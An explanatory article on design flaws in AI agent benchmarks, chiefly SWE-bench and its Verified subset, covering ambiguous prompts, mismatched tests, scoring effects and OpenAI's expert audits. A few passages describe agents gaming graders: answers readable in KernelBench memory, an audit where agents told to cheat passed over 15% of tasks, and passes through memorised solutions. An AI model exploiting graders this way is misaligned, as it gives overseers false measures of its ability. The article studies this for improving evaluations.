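# Design flaws in agent benchmarks: ambiguous prompts and tests that do not match the task

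## What an agent benchmark task consists of and where it can go wrong

An agent benchmark is a collection of tasks for measuring how well an AI agent can complete a piece of work. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a browser. Each task consists of an instruction, a computer environment, and an automatic check that decides whether the agent passed once it has finished. The score is the percentage of tasks passed. AI companies publish these scores with new models, and OpenAI also uses them in decisions about deployment and safety, according to its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

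A benchmark's final percentage can misstate what an agent can do. A check may reject correct work, accept incorrect work, or enforce a requirement that the instruction leaves out. A task with any such construction error is a flawed task, and its result is indistinguishable from a sound task's in the final percentage.

### How a task differs from a question

In a question-and-answer test such as MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, each item consists of a question and the letter of the right answer. Marking a response means comparing two letters. Such items have errors too, such as a wrong letter in the answer key, but there are few places where an error can occur.

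An agent's output may be a changed program, a data file or a written reply, and usually many different versions would be correct. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a checklist for people who build or use such benchmarks, traces the difficulty of benchmarking agents to two requirements: the benchmark must set up an environment and tools as well as a question, and it must judge an unstructured result. No answer key can list every correct program, so whoever writes the task must write a procedure that recognises correct work in forms they have never seen.

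Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, which presents an auditing tool called BenchGuard, take a task apart into four pieces:

- The instruction, or prompt, is the text that the agent receives.
- The environment is the machine it works on, with its files, data and installed software. Usually this is a container, a sealed package that recreates the same machine for every attempt.
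- The reference solution is the task author's own solution, which the agent normally does not see.
- The grader is whatever decides pass or fail. It may be a set of unit tests (short programs that check one behaviour each), a string match, a check of the machine's final state, or a second language model acting as judge.

Benchmarks use the reference solution in different ways. ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks from fields such as computational biology and geoscience, has a grading script for each task that compares the agent's output with the reference program's output. An error in the reference program therefore directly affects the score. SWE-bench, a benchmark of programming tasks, uses the human-written fix only to confirm that the tests work, and does not compare the agent's code with it.

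Each piece of a task can look reasonable by itself. Tu and colleagues emphasize mismatches between the pieces, which a reviewer cannot notice by reading only the instruction or only the grading script.

### How SWE-bench scores a task

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built the 2,294 tasks in *SWE-bench* from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Users report a bug or request a feature by filing an "issue", and programmers propose a fix as a "pull request", often with new tests. The researchers kept accepted pull requests that resolved an issue and changed test files. From each one, they used the changes to files with a word such as "test" in their path as the tests, and all other changes as the reference solution, which they called the "gold patch".

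One task comes from SymPy, a library for symbolic algebra. A user had reported that the function `kernS` crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)` because the code read a variable before giving it a value. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), which announced a subset of 500 tasks that software developers had screened, presents this task as an example of a good one, so it shows how the scoring is meant to work.

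The benchmark's software restores SymPy to its state just before the fix. The agent gets the text of the issue and the whole repository, but not the tests. SWE-bench repositories average about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines of code, not counting tests. The agent edits the code, and its edits are exported as a patch, a file that lists which lines to change. The software applies this patch to the old repository, adds the test files from the original pull request, and runs two sets of hidden tests.

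The fail-to-pass tests are those that failed before the human fix and passed after it. They check whether the agent has repaired the fault. For the SymPy task, the added test asserts that `kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)")` now returns `2*x/(x-1)`, the same case as in the bug report. The pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after the human fix, and they check whether the agent has broken anything else. The median SWE-bench task has 51 of these tests.

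*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) has a convenient notation for this. Let R be the repository before the fix, X the agent's patch, and R∘X the repository with the patch applied. With F for the fail-to-pass tests and P for the pass-to-pass tests, the rule is:

resolved(X) = 1 if every test in F ∪ P passes on R∘X, and 0 otherwise.

There is no partial credit. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) points out that a half-finished repair, a repair that breaks something else and an attempt that yields no valid patch all count the same.

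Before admitting a task, Jimenez and colleagues ran its tests on R and again on R∘X*, where X* is the gold patch, and required at least one test to change from fail to pass. This check is sensible, but it establishes only that one particular solution can pass. The tests may still reject a different correct solution or accept a wrong one, and most of the flaws described below involve one of these two problems.

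The agent receives the old code and the issue, which Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, describes as what a maintainer of the project would see. This slightly overstates what the agent has, because a maintainer could also ask the reporter what they meant and read the pull request discussion, where people sometimes settled details that the tests then required.

### Task validity and outcome validity

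Whether a pass or fail means what it seems to mean comes down, for Zhu and colleagues, to two conditions. A task has task validity when it can be solved if and only if the agent has the ability being measured. It has outcome validity when the grader returns a pass if and only if the agent did in fact do the task. Put together:

has the ability ⇔ does the task ⇔ receives a pass.

Each arrow can fail in either direction, and Zhu and colleagues' survey of earlier problems includes examples, two of which concern task validity. WebArena tests browser agents on simulated websites, and a limit on how many requests those sites accepted stopped agents from completing tasks, so even a capable agent would fail, which is a false negative. τ-bench, which tests agents on customer service, produced false positives. Some of its requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket,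 and the agent should recognise this and refuse. An agent that returned an empty reply also passed, although it could neither look up a booking nor interpret a ticket rule.

Outcome validity can also fail in both directions. On SWE-bench Verified, a patch that does not fix the issue can pass because the unit tests miss an important edge case (a false positive). *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool called Auto Benchmark Audit, describes a test that compares a program's output with a stored text character by character, including a blank line break at the end. A program that prints the right content without that line break fails (a false negative).

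Whether a flaw violates task validity or outcome validity can depend on what one takes "the task" to be. Suppose the hidden tests check for something the prompt never mentions. If the task is what the prompt describes, the agent did it and the grader was wrong, so outcome validity has failed. If the task is what the tests check, an able agent could not have done it, so task validity has failed. The distinction matters little here, since the able agent is marked as failing either way.

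### Six kinds of flaw

A task can be hard without being flawed. To tell the difference, Wang and colleagues imagine giving only the prompt to five competent developers in the field, and ask whether most of them would produce something that the tests accept. The task is sound if the developers would understand what to do and merely find it difficult. It is also sound if the prompt is vague but any specialist would fill the gap in the same way. This still requires a good deal of judgement, because two careful reviewers may disagree about what a specialist can "reasonably infer", however the term is defined.

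An underspecified prompt omits a requirement that the grader enforces and that the agent cannot reasonably infer. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes another SymPy task, sympy-18199, with this flaw. The original pull request fixed three separate issues in one function, and the hidden tests cover all three, but the prompt describes only one. Agents often fixed the issue they were given but failed the tests for the other two.

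With a misleading prompt, the agent receives a specification that the grader contradicts, so obedience leads to a fail. Tu and colleagues found two clear cases in ScienceAgentBench, and the benchmark's authors confirmed both:

- The instruction names the data file `ecg_1000hz.csv`, but the reference solution reads `bio_eventrelated_100hz.csv`. An agent that follows the instruction analyses different data from the reference program, whose output is the standard for the grade.
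- The instruction specifies a list of drugs in SMILES, a notation that writes out a molecule's structure as a string of characters. The grading script searches the list for drug names such as "Foscarnet". A correctly formatted answer contains no names for it to find.

The two cases look alike to the agent, but fixing the first means changing the file name in the instruction, while fixing the second means writing a new grading script.

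An overly strict test fails correct work because it enforces implementation details that are not in the prompt. In pylint-4551, another example from OpenAI, the issue is that a tool for drawing diagrams of Python code ignores type hints. The human fix introduced a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the test file imports that function by name. If a patch solves the problem without a function of that name, the import fails and none of the tests in the file run. Jimenez and colleagues tried to exclude such tasks by removing those whose tests produced import errors before the fix, because such names are arbitrary and a human developer could not guess them either. Their filter missed this task, and so did the developers who screened SWE-bench Verified.

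Low-coverage tests check too little, so incomplete or wrong work passes. Zhu and colleagues give the example of `relu`, a function that returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. If a grader tests it only on negative numbers, a program that always returns zero would pass.

The reference solution can itself be wrong. In one ScienceAgentBench task, Tu and colleagues traced the error to a confusion between Pearson's r, the correlation between two quantities, and R², the share of variation that a model explains. In a simple linear fit, an r of 0.8 corresponds to an R² of 0.64. If the grader compares outputs with the reference, it fails agents that compute the correct quantity and passes those that repeat the error.

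An environment fault is a problem with the machine the agent works on. Wang and colleagues describe a prompt that tells the agent to inspect a project's history with `git log`, in a container that has neither `git` nor any history. Environment faults can also inflate scores. KernelBench, which has models write code for graphics processors, left the correct answers in the processor's memory, where an agent's code could read them.

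One task can have several flaws. In scikit-learn-14520, from a machine-learning library, a user reports that a function ignores its `copy` setting and asks whether they have missed something. The hidden test requires a warning that the setting is deprecated, which nothing in the issue suggests, so the prompt is underspecified. The test is also overly strict because it requires the exact wording of the warning, which the programmers chose in a discussion the agent could not see. OpenAI used the case to illustrate overly specific tests, but it could equally illustrate underspecified prompts.

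Different groups have classified the same defects differently. OpenAI's four current labels come from its review of SWE-bench Pro, a later benchmark of longer programming tasks. BenchGuard has 14 subcategories, and Auto Benchmark Audit has three broad categories. These categories correspond roughly as follows.

| Kind of flaw | OpenAI | BenchGuard (Tu and colleagues) | Auto Benchmark Audit (Wang and colleagues) |
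|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified prompt | Underspecified prompts (earlier "wide tests") | Instruction: underspecified, or infeasible as written | Instruction |
| Misleading prompt | Misleading prompt | Instruction: contradiction; Evaluation: mismatch with the specification | Instruction or Evaluation |
| Overly strict test | Overly strict tests (earlier "narrow tests") | Evaluation: judge bias, incomplete output coverage, tolerance too tight, unhandled randomness | Evaluation ("too narrow") |
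| Low-coverage test | Low-coverage tests | Evaluation: tolerance too loose; otherwise no close match | Evaluation ("too broad") |
| Wrong reference solution | No separate label | Ground truth: wrong logic, data or format | Evaluation |
| Environment fault | No separate label | Environment: dependencies, paths or resources | Environment |

OpenAI has acknowledged such faults, despite the gaps in its column. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* describes tests in the original SWE-bench that could fail because of the operating system or the Python version.

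Some similar labels refer to opposite flaws. OpenAI's old term "wide tests" referred to tests that check more than the prompt describes and so fail good work, whereas "too broad" in Auto Benchmark Audit refers to tests that let bad work through. A low-coverage test in OpenAI's sense passes incomplete work, while "incomplete output coverage" in BenchGuard means that the grader cannot handle every valid output format, which usually causes a correct agent to fail.

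## Why complicated tasks invite errors, and what an error does to a score

Many of the flaws described above result from a small detail, such as a file name, a function name or a line break. People who build and audit benchmarks have proposed several reasons why such details go wrong so often in agent tasks. Some follow from how the tasks are built, while others come from experiments in economics and psychology on how people misjudge what others know and overlook other solutions.

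### More requirements have to agree

An agent task can easily contain thirty requirements, such as where to save a file, which columns it needs, how to round, and what to do with missing values. Each requirement must be the same in the instruction, the reference solution and the grader, and it must be possible to meet in the environment.

To see how this adds up, suppose that each requirement has a 1% chance of a mismatch somewhere, and that a mismatch in one requirement has no bearing on the others. The 1% is an invented figure. The probability that a task with n requirements is flawed is then

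1 − 0.99ⁿ.

This comes to 4.9% for a task with 5 requirements and 26% for a task with 30. Whoever writes the longer task is about five times as likely to produce a flawed one, even with the same care over each detail.

It is doubtful that errors are independent, though. An author who has misunderstood a file format will probably get several requirements wrong at once. Engineers who reviewed SWE-bench Pro for OpenAI often gave one task several labels. Wang and colleagues' automated audit found 14,024 major issues in 34,285 tasks, or about 0.41 per task. If those issues had fallen at random, about 34% of the tasks would have had at least one, but only 25.7% did. This is weak evidence of clustering, since their tool sometimes reports the same defect more than once.

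When mismatches cluster, fewer tasks are flawed. If each of 30 requirements had a 1% chance of a mismatch but all went wrong together or not at all, only 1% of tasks would be flawed. If no task had more than one mismatch, 30% would be flawed, so 26% is close to the worst case. But 1% may be too low for long tasks, because requirements can also contradict each other, and the number of pairs rises from 10 with 5 requirements to 435 with 30. The calculation is therefore more reliable for the direction of the effect than for its size, and Wang and colleagues do report more flaws in fields with complicated environments or grading.

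Bercovich (2026), in *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, concludes that instructions should be short. He regards every extra token (a word or piece of a word) as another opportunity to introduce an ambiguity or a detail that the tests miss. He has written and reviewed tasks since August 2025 for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, and says he probably feels more strongly about brevity than its typical reviewer.

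A short instruction can involve many requirements. In the task Bercovich spent the most time on, the agent must install Windows XP in a virtual machine (a simulated computer), name the administrator account `tb-admin`, and leave the login screen visible over a remote connection. The instruction is a few short paragraphs, but his grader searches the virtual disk for 12 Windows files and requires a screenshot to match reference images of the login screen by at least 85%. To confirm that the account exists, the grader checks for the account's picture, which is on the disk only if certain setup scripts ran during installation. The instruction does not mention those scripts, so an agent could apparently create the account another way, follow the instruction fully, and still fail. Terminal-Bench left this task out of its official set because it took too long to run, not because of this mismatch.

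### Many right answers, one reference

A task's author usually solves it in one way, and tests built around that solution may check for features that other correct solutions lack. Bercovich often sees tests that check for a particular software library when only the output matters. In one task he reviewed, the agent had to set permissions on a Linux machine so that only certain people could perform certain operations. Some tests tried out the operations, while others inspected the permission settings. If two settings have the same effect, a test that inspects the settings could fail an answer that works.

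Some tasks have no stable right answer. Bercovich wrote one about word2vec, a method that represents words as lists of numbers, and was never satisfied with the check for it. The usual check is to take the numbers for "queen", subtract "woman", add "man", and see whether "king" is among the closest words. Over 25 runs, "king" was always among the top 75, but its position varied from 1 to 40. Requiring it to be in the top ten would sometimes fail a sound solution by chance, while accepting the top 75 would pass all 25 runs and perhaps some poor solutions too.

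One remedy is to keep the person who writes the tests from seeing the reference solution. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), a set of 61 programming tasks that develop in stages, uses separate workspaces for writing the tests and writing the solution. The test writer works from a description of the required behaviour, so they cannot copy the quirks of one program into the tests. This does not help if the description is ambiguous and both writers read it the same way.

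### Authors who already know the answer

Tu and colleagues interpret many benchmark flaws as the result of two psychological effects, the curse of knowledge and solution fixation.

The curse of knowledge is the difficulty of ignoring what you know when you predict the judgement of someone who does not know it. Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, measured it with company earnings. They gave 51 business students reports on eight companies, with figures up to 1979, and asked them to predict the earnings for 1980. Other students then received the same reports with the actual 1980 earnings filled in. These informed students traded assets whose payout was the average prediction of the uninformed group, so they had to disregard the 1980 figure to price the assets correctly. The researchers modelled an informed student's estimate of that prediction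 as

estimate = w × (actual earnings) + (1 − w) × (uninformed prediction).

The value of w ranges from 0, for a student who ignores the extra information, to 1, for a student who assumes that everybody has it. Market prices settled between these extremes. Other students estimated the prediction without trading and were paid if they came close. They were biased too, and telling them the right answer after each guess made no consistent difference, although these groups had only 19 and 13 members. Trading reduced the bias by about half.

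One of the eight reports shows how the bias could arise. It said an acquisition had lowered Diamond Shamrock's 1979 earnings by about 30 cents a share, and that the impact should be smaller in 1980. Earnings then rose from $3.37 to $3.66. Camerer and colleagues suggest that a student who knew the 1980 figure would see the 30 cents as an obvious clue, although it stands out only because it explains the result. Similarly, when authors reread their own prompts, a hint that seems to them to settle a question may mean little to a reader who has not seen the solution.

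Bercovich describes an invoice-processing task with typing errors in the data. The task author's solution might match misspelt words by Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one word into another. This is less fair than it looks, because the task author chose both the errors and the method, and could just as easily have chosen errors that the method misses. Bercovich is suspicious of any reference solution that goes straight to the answer without first running commands to find out what is wrong.

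A second reviewer may not help. Wang and colleagues argue that experts in a field are the least likely to state their assumptions, and that reviewers from outside the field do not know enough to notice what is missing.

Solution fixation is the tendency to stay close to a solution one has already seen. *Computer-based 'mental set' tasks*, by Neroni, Vasconcelos and Crilly, describes the original experiments, which Jansson and Smith ran in 1991. They asked designers to come up with objects such as a spill-proof coffee cup, and showed some of them a picture of an existing design. Those who saw the picture tended to repeat its features, even though the researchers had deliberately included bad ones, and even when the instructions warned against them. Some later attempts to reproduce the effect failed. Crilly (2019), in *Creativity and fixation in the real world*, also cautions that design work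 in a laboratory may differ a good deal from practice.

Task authors are normally attached to their own solutions. This resembles what psychologists call a mental set, where a method that has worked before stops people from considering alternatives. Neroni and colleagues studied it by having 36 people with engineering qualifications design bridges in a computer game. Some bridges could only be built with every available support point. Participants who got used to building this way later missed cheaper designs when fewer supports would have been enough. In the same way, an author who has solved a task once may not think of other solutions that the tests ought to accept.

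These findings concern earnings forecasts, coffee cups and bridges, and they apply to benchmark tasks only by analogy. The analogy is plausible for tasks that an expert writes from scratch, but it fits the prompts in SWE-bench less well, because the users who reported the bugs did not know the fix. There the curse of knowledge is more likely to affect the people who check the tasks. OpenAI's engineers, for instance, judged SWE-bench Pro tasks with the reference solution in front of them. Someone who has just read the answer may overestimate how much an agent could infer from the prompt, and so approve an underspecified task.

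### Prompts written for other people

A simpler explanation for the errors in SWE-bench and SWE-bench Pro is that nobody wrote their source material to test agents. OpenAI points out that people used issues and pull requests to work together, often through long exchanges. The programmers wrote the tests to check the particular change they had settled on in these exchanges, which the agent does not see.

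*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) cites an inspection of SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench, by the developers of the bug-fixing system Agentless. They judged that 10.0% of the issue descriptions lacked necessary information, such as a name or an exact string that the tests required. The makers of SWE-bench Pro tried to prevent this by adding lists of requirements and interfaces (the names and inputs of the functions to be written) to the prompts. The same paper notes that these additions can reduce ambiguity but also change the task, since working from a user's complaint is different from working from a prepared specification. By Bercovich's reasoning, they also add text that must agree with the tests.

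### Checking long tasks is expensive

These errors are hard to catch before a benchmark comes out. OpenAI needed several extensive human labelling campaigns to find the problems in SWE-bench Verified, and it says such checks were costly or impractical at scale until recently. A reviewer must wait 30 to 60 minutes for the installation to see the Windows XP task work even once. The largest projects, such as having AI agents write a C compiler, are so expensive to run that Bercovich believes trust in their results depends on the reviewer's credibility. He also thinks the growing market for such tasks pushes authors to deliver them quickly, often without a thorough attempt to break the grader.

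SWE-bench uses an easy check, running the reference solution through the grader, but this cannot reveal an error that the two share. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026), which tests agents on electrical engineering, describes a case where the agents were right and the grader was wrong. The benchmark's own safeguards could not have caught the error, and only a comparison of several agents' results revealed it. The paper proposes that when every agent fails a task in the same way, developers should suspect the task first, but have a person inspect it because the agents may all share a weakness. Applying this rule during the benchmark's construction exposed unstated conventions and overly strict comparisons, and the agents' results recovered once the developers corrected these flaws.

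### Bercovich's rule for instructions and tests

Bercovich traces many bad tasks to the habit of writing benchmark tasks like prompts. Someone writing a prompt wants the agent to succeed, so they repeat themselves, give hints and spell out the steps. A benchmark is meant to test whether the agent can succeed. Bercovich wants task writers to describe the desired end result once, as they would to an experienced engineer, and leave the method to the agent. He also dislikes what he calls clerical difficulty, where a task measures formatting because, for example, an agent fails for putting a dollar sign in a field where the test expected a plain number.

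Bercovich's rule is that meeting a task's instructions should imply passing its tests, which is one direction of outcome validity. Underspecified prompts, misleading prompts and overly strict tests all break this rule, but low-coverage tests don't, and even a grader that passed everything would satisfy it. Task authors therefore also need to check that passing the tests implies meeting the instructions. Bercovich suggests doing this by telling agents to cheat and seeing on which tasks they succeed. He cites an audit he and colleagues carried out of five public benchmarks of command-line tasks, in which cheating worked on over 15% of the tasks.

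The rule can conflict with Bercovich's preference for brevity. The pylint task described earlier would have satisfied the rule if its prompt had included one more sentence naming the function `get_annotation`. Removing that name from the tests would also have worked and kept the prompt short, but someone would have had to rewrite tests that the benchmark had collected automatically. Bercovich presents his guidelines as personal opinions drawn from reviewing, so they are better evidence that these faults occur than of how common each one is.

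### How flawed tasks change a score

A simple model shows what such errors do to a benchmark's result. Suppose that a share r of the tasks reject valid work, because of an underspecified prompt or an overly strict test, for example. Another share l accept nearly anything. The remaining 1 − r − l are sound. Let p be the agent's pass rate on the sound tasks, m its pass rate on the tasks that reject valid work, and g its pass rate on the tasks that accept nearly anything. The overall score S is the average of the three pass rates, weighted by the number of tasks of each kind:

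S = (1 − r − l)p + rm + lg.

On tasks that accept nearly anything, g should be close to 1 for every agent. On tasks that reject valid work, m should be close to 0, because an agent that has only the prompt should usually fail. m can be higher if the agent guesses well, for instance by choosing the same function name as the original programmer. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (El Filali and Bedar, 2026) describes prompts that omit a file path the grader relies on, and argues that the result then reflects guesswork rather than capability. However, resolving an unclear request is arguably a skill too.

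An agent can also pass such tasks through contamination, meaning that the benchmark's tasks or solutions were in the model's training data. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticises tests that require class names exactly as the maintainers wrote them, so that a model must either guess the names or have memorised the code. OpenAI found that its model GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that OpenAI considered almost impossible. The tests for one of these tasks require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the prompt does not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned this parameter and linked it to a particular release of the software. This suggests that m is above zero for at least some real models.

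If r = 0.16, l = 0.05 and g = 1, then 79% of the tasks are sound and S = 0.79p + 0.16m + 0.05. These values and the four agents below are invented.

| Agent | p (sound tasks) | m (tasks that reject valid work) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0 | 76.1% |
| B | 0.80 | 0.5 | 76.2% |
| C | 0.80 | 0 | 68.2% |
| D | 1.00 | 0 | 84.0% |

Agent D solves every sound task and still scores only 84%. Anyone unaware of the flaws would conclude that it has 16 points left to gain. This lowered ceiling also hides progress by strong agents. An agent that halves its failure rate on sound tasks, from 2% to 1%, raises its score only from 82.4% to 83.2%.

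The flaws also narrow the gaps between agents. A and C differ by 10 points on sound tasks but by 7.9 points in the score, because only the 79% of tasks that are sound contribute to the gap.

The scores put agents A and B in the wrong order. B is worse at the work, but it has memorised solutions to half of the tasks whose tests reject valid work, which adds 8 points and puts it just ahead. With these numbers, B overtakes A once m exceeds about 0.49. An agent that had memorised solutions to all of those tasks could beat A with a p of only 0.70, scoring 76.3%. Memorisation would also stop people from finding these tasks by looking for ones that every agent fails, since some agents would pass them.

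Calculating p from the score requires knowing m. Even with an exact count of the flawed tasks, a score of 76.1% is consistent with any p from 0.70 to 0.90. Here p is 0.70 if the agent has memorised every task that rejects valid work, and 0.90 if it has memorised none.

Strong agents lose the most points in this model. With m = 0, the score is below p by 0.21p − 0.05, which is 13.9 points for an agent with p = 0.9 but 1.3 points for one with p = 0.3. Below a p of about 0.24, the score is too high, because the free passes outnumber the unfair failures.

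*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), a study of image-recognition benchmarks, finds a partly similar pattern with wrong labels and suggests that they may affect strong models most. On a sample of 598 images, corrected labels and lenient scoring raised the best model's accuracy by 10.5 points. The models' ranking changed much less. Kendall's τ, which measures agreement between two rankings and equals 1 when they are identical, was 0.90 between the old and new rankings. Flawed items may therefore lower scores more readily than they reverse ranks. However, an image label is far simpler than an agent task, and many of the study's corrections came from automated judges.

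The formula also simplifies how flaws are distributed. A real test may reject some correct solutions and accept others, in which case m depends partly on whether an agent's usual style resembles the reference solution. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected version of a set of very difficult exam questions, warns that flaws concentrated in certain subjects or levels of difficulty could favour some families of models over others. Such flaws could also distort p. If most of the flawed tasks are hard, the remaining sound tasks are easier than the benchmark was meant to be, and an agent's pass rate on them overstates how it would do on a fully repaired set.

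## Expert review of SWE-bench and SWE-bench Verified

The shares of flawed tasks in the example above are invented. Real figures are hard to get because someone has to read each task closely enough to judge whether its tests are fair. OpenAI has had software engineers do this twice for SWE-bench. In 2024, they screened the original tasks, and 500 of the ones they approved became SWE-bench Verified. In an audit published in February 2026, engineers re-examined the approved tasks that one of OpenAI's models kept failing and found serious flaws in more than half.

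### The 2024 screening

OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench to track its models' ability to work autonomously, which it treats as a possible source of risk. Its staff noticed that some tasks were very hard or impossible for reasons unrelated to programming skill, so the benchmark underestimated the models. Underestimating a model is a worse error than overestimating it when the aim is to spot dangerous abilities early.

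OpenAI recruited 93 developers experienced in Python to review 1,699 tasks, chosen at random from the original 2,294 in SWE-bench. Its own engineers first labelled 50 tasks with particular care, and developers had to pass a test on similar tasks before joining. They did not need to know the projects beforehand, but they had time to study the code.

Three developers reviewed each task separately. They rated from 0 to 3 how underspecified the issue was and how likely the fail-to-pass tests were to reject valid solutions. OpenAI kept the most severe of the three developers' ratings and discarded tasks rated 2 or 3, so a single 2 was enough to remove a task. The developers also estimated how long the fix would take and could note any other major problem.

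By this standard, 38.3% of the tasks had underspecified issues and 61.1% had tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks for these and other major problems. At least 31.1% of the tasks (38.3 + 61.1 − 68.3) had both problems, which is about four fifths of those with an underspecified issue. This overlap makes sense, since a missing detail in the issue does little harm unless a test depends on it.

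The true rates are probably lower, and OpenAI says its filter was likely overzealous. If each of the three developers wrongly objected to 10% of sound tasks, independently of the others, at least one would object to 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27% of sound tasks. On many tasks, however, all three developers agreed. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) counts 112 tasks where all three thought the tests were likely to reject valid solutions, although they found the issue clear and reported no other major problem.

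The screening removed a larger share of long tasks than of shorter ones. The developers expected about 22% of the sample, or some 377 tasks, to take an hour or more. OpenAI included as many of the surviving long tasks as it could in the final 500 and filled the remaining places at random, yet the set has only 45 long tasks. If those 45 are all that survived, about 12% of the long tasks passed the screening, compared with about 37% of the shorter ones. This fits the argument that complicated tasks are more likely to contain errors, although reviewers also have more to object to in a long task.

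OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 33.2% on the remaining tasks, compared with 16% on the original benchmark, using Agentless, the best of the open-source agent programs OpenAI tried. Part of the gain came from the larger share of shorter tasks. But scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated length, most clearly among the shorter ones, which suggests that the screening had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

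Still, many of the removed tasks must have been solvable. If GPT-4o had failed all of them, all its passes on the original benchmark would have come from the 31.7% of tasks that were kept, and it would have scored about 50% on those. It actually scored 33.2%, which implies that it passed roughly 8% of the removed tasks.

### The 2026 audit

Developers came to routinely report SWE-bench Verified scores when announcing new models. By February 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the slowdown, OpenAI ran o3 on the benchmark 64 times and selected the 138 tasks that it did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each task. Whenever one reported a flaw, another team checked it.

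The reviewers found material flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%), flaws that made a task extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or person. In 49 tasks (35.5%), overly strict tests enforced particular implementation details. In another 26 (18.8%), the tests checked for functions that the issue did not mention, so the prompt was underspecified. The remaining 7 (5.1%) had other problems. Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, an interview with Mia Glaese and Olivia Watkins of OpenAI, confirms the counts of 49 and 26.

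All 82 tasks had passed the 2024 screening, in which three developers reviewed each task and a single severe rating was enough to remove it. Glaese says in the interview that three reviews per task were necessary and that perhaps there should have been more.

Watkins gives another reason why the 2026 reviewers did better. She tells Latent Space that it is much easier to find a problem by looking at a very capable agent's best attempt than by considering the task in the abstract, and she believes these reviewers could see the models' solutions. A sensible patch that fails one test shows a reviewer which requirement is in dispute. In August 2024 the best agents solved only 20% of SWE-bench, so few such patches existed.

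Seeing the attempts could also bias reviewers. After reading a plausible patch, they may be too quick to decide that the test it failed is flawed, just as they may be too quick to call a prompt clear after reading the reference solution. The extra check by another team reduces this risk but does not remove it if that team saw the same patches. Readers can judge the flaws for themselves in the tasks that OpenAI describes in detail.

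### A missing function name and two missing issues

The issue in pylint-4551, the task whose tests import a function called `get_annotation`, concerns Python type hints, which specify what kind of value a variable should hold. The user's example is a class whose constructor takes `a: str = None`. The hint `str` marks `a` as text, but the diagram tool, pyreverse, cannot infer this from the default value, `None`. The user would like the diagram to show "something like" `a : String`.

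An agent could add code that reads the type hint where pyreverse collects a class's attributes, or write a function equivalent to `get_annotation` but name it `read_type_hint`. Either solution would fail when the tests import `get_annotation`, before they check any diagrams.

OpenAI acknowledges that some models might happen to write a function with the right name. The issue gives no reason to choose that name over many other natural ones.

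The other example, sympy-18199, concerns a function in SymPy called `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)`. It looks for whole numbers x that satisfy

xⁿ ≡ a (mod p),

which means that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. A user reports that the function misses the root x = 0 when a is a multiple of p. In their example, a is 17 × 17, n is 5 and p is 17. Dividing 289 by 17 leaves no remainder, and neither does dividing 0⁵ by 17, so 0 is a root, but the function does not return it. An agent can fix this with one extra check for whether a is divisible by p.

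The hidden tests also cover the two other issues from the same pull request. According to the pull request's summary, `nthroot_mod` now supports composite moduli, meaning values of p that are not prime. Supporting these takes much more work than fixing the missing zero. To solve x² ≡ 1 (mod 15), for instance, a program would normally split 15 into 3 and 5, find the roots for each (1 and 2 for 3, and 1 and 4 for 5), and combine them into the four solutions 1, 4, 11 and 14. The agent receives only the report about the missing zero, which does not mention composite moduli. The letter p even suggests that the modulus is prime, since mathematicians usually reserve p for primes.

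The SymPy task is harder to repair than the pylint one because it would require either adding the text of two more issues to the prompt or removing the tests for them. Aggarwal and Hu cite the developers of PAIChecker, an auditing tool, who found that the pull request does not match the issue in 13.6% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. The developers' definition of a mismatch includes more than the kind of problem found in the SymPy task.

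Some tasks have faults that better wording would not fix. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) lists three: astropy-7606, where the reference solution fails the task's tests; matplotlib-20488, where a test passes or fails unpredictably; and django-10097, where file paths are missing. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page that tracks models' scores, marks the benchmark as "Flawed". Epoch uses only the 484 of 500 tasks that it has validated on its own computers.

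### The highest score an agent could reach

The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of SWE-bench Verified. An agent that failed all of them and passed everything else would score 83.6%, the lowered ceiling given by the score formula. The best score at the time of the audit was 80.9%, 2.7 points below that ceiling. If the agent with that score failed all 82 flawed tasks, it passed about 97% of the others, and better programming could add at most 13 or 14 tasks.

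SWE-bench's creators put the ceiling higher, at 87% to 95%, according to Latent Space. To reach 87%, an agent would have to pass at least 17 of the 82 flawed tasks. That is possible, because OpenAI calls these tasks "extremely difficult or impossible", so some may be solvable, and an agent can pass some of them by choosing the right name. But a ceiling that depends on lucky or informed guesses differs between models.

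### Why 59.4% is not the rate for the whole benchmark

OpenAI chose the 138 tasks because o3 had trouble with them. Flawed tests can cause such trouble, so flawed tasks make up a larger share of the sample than of the full benchmark.

The auditors did not review the other 362 tasks. If a share u of those are flawed, the share for the whole benchmark is

(82 + 362u) / 500.

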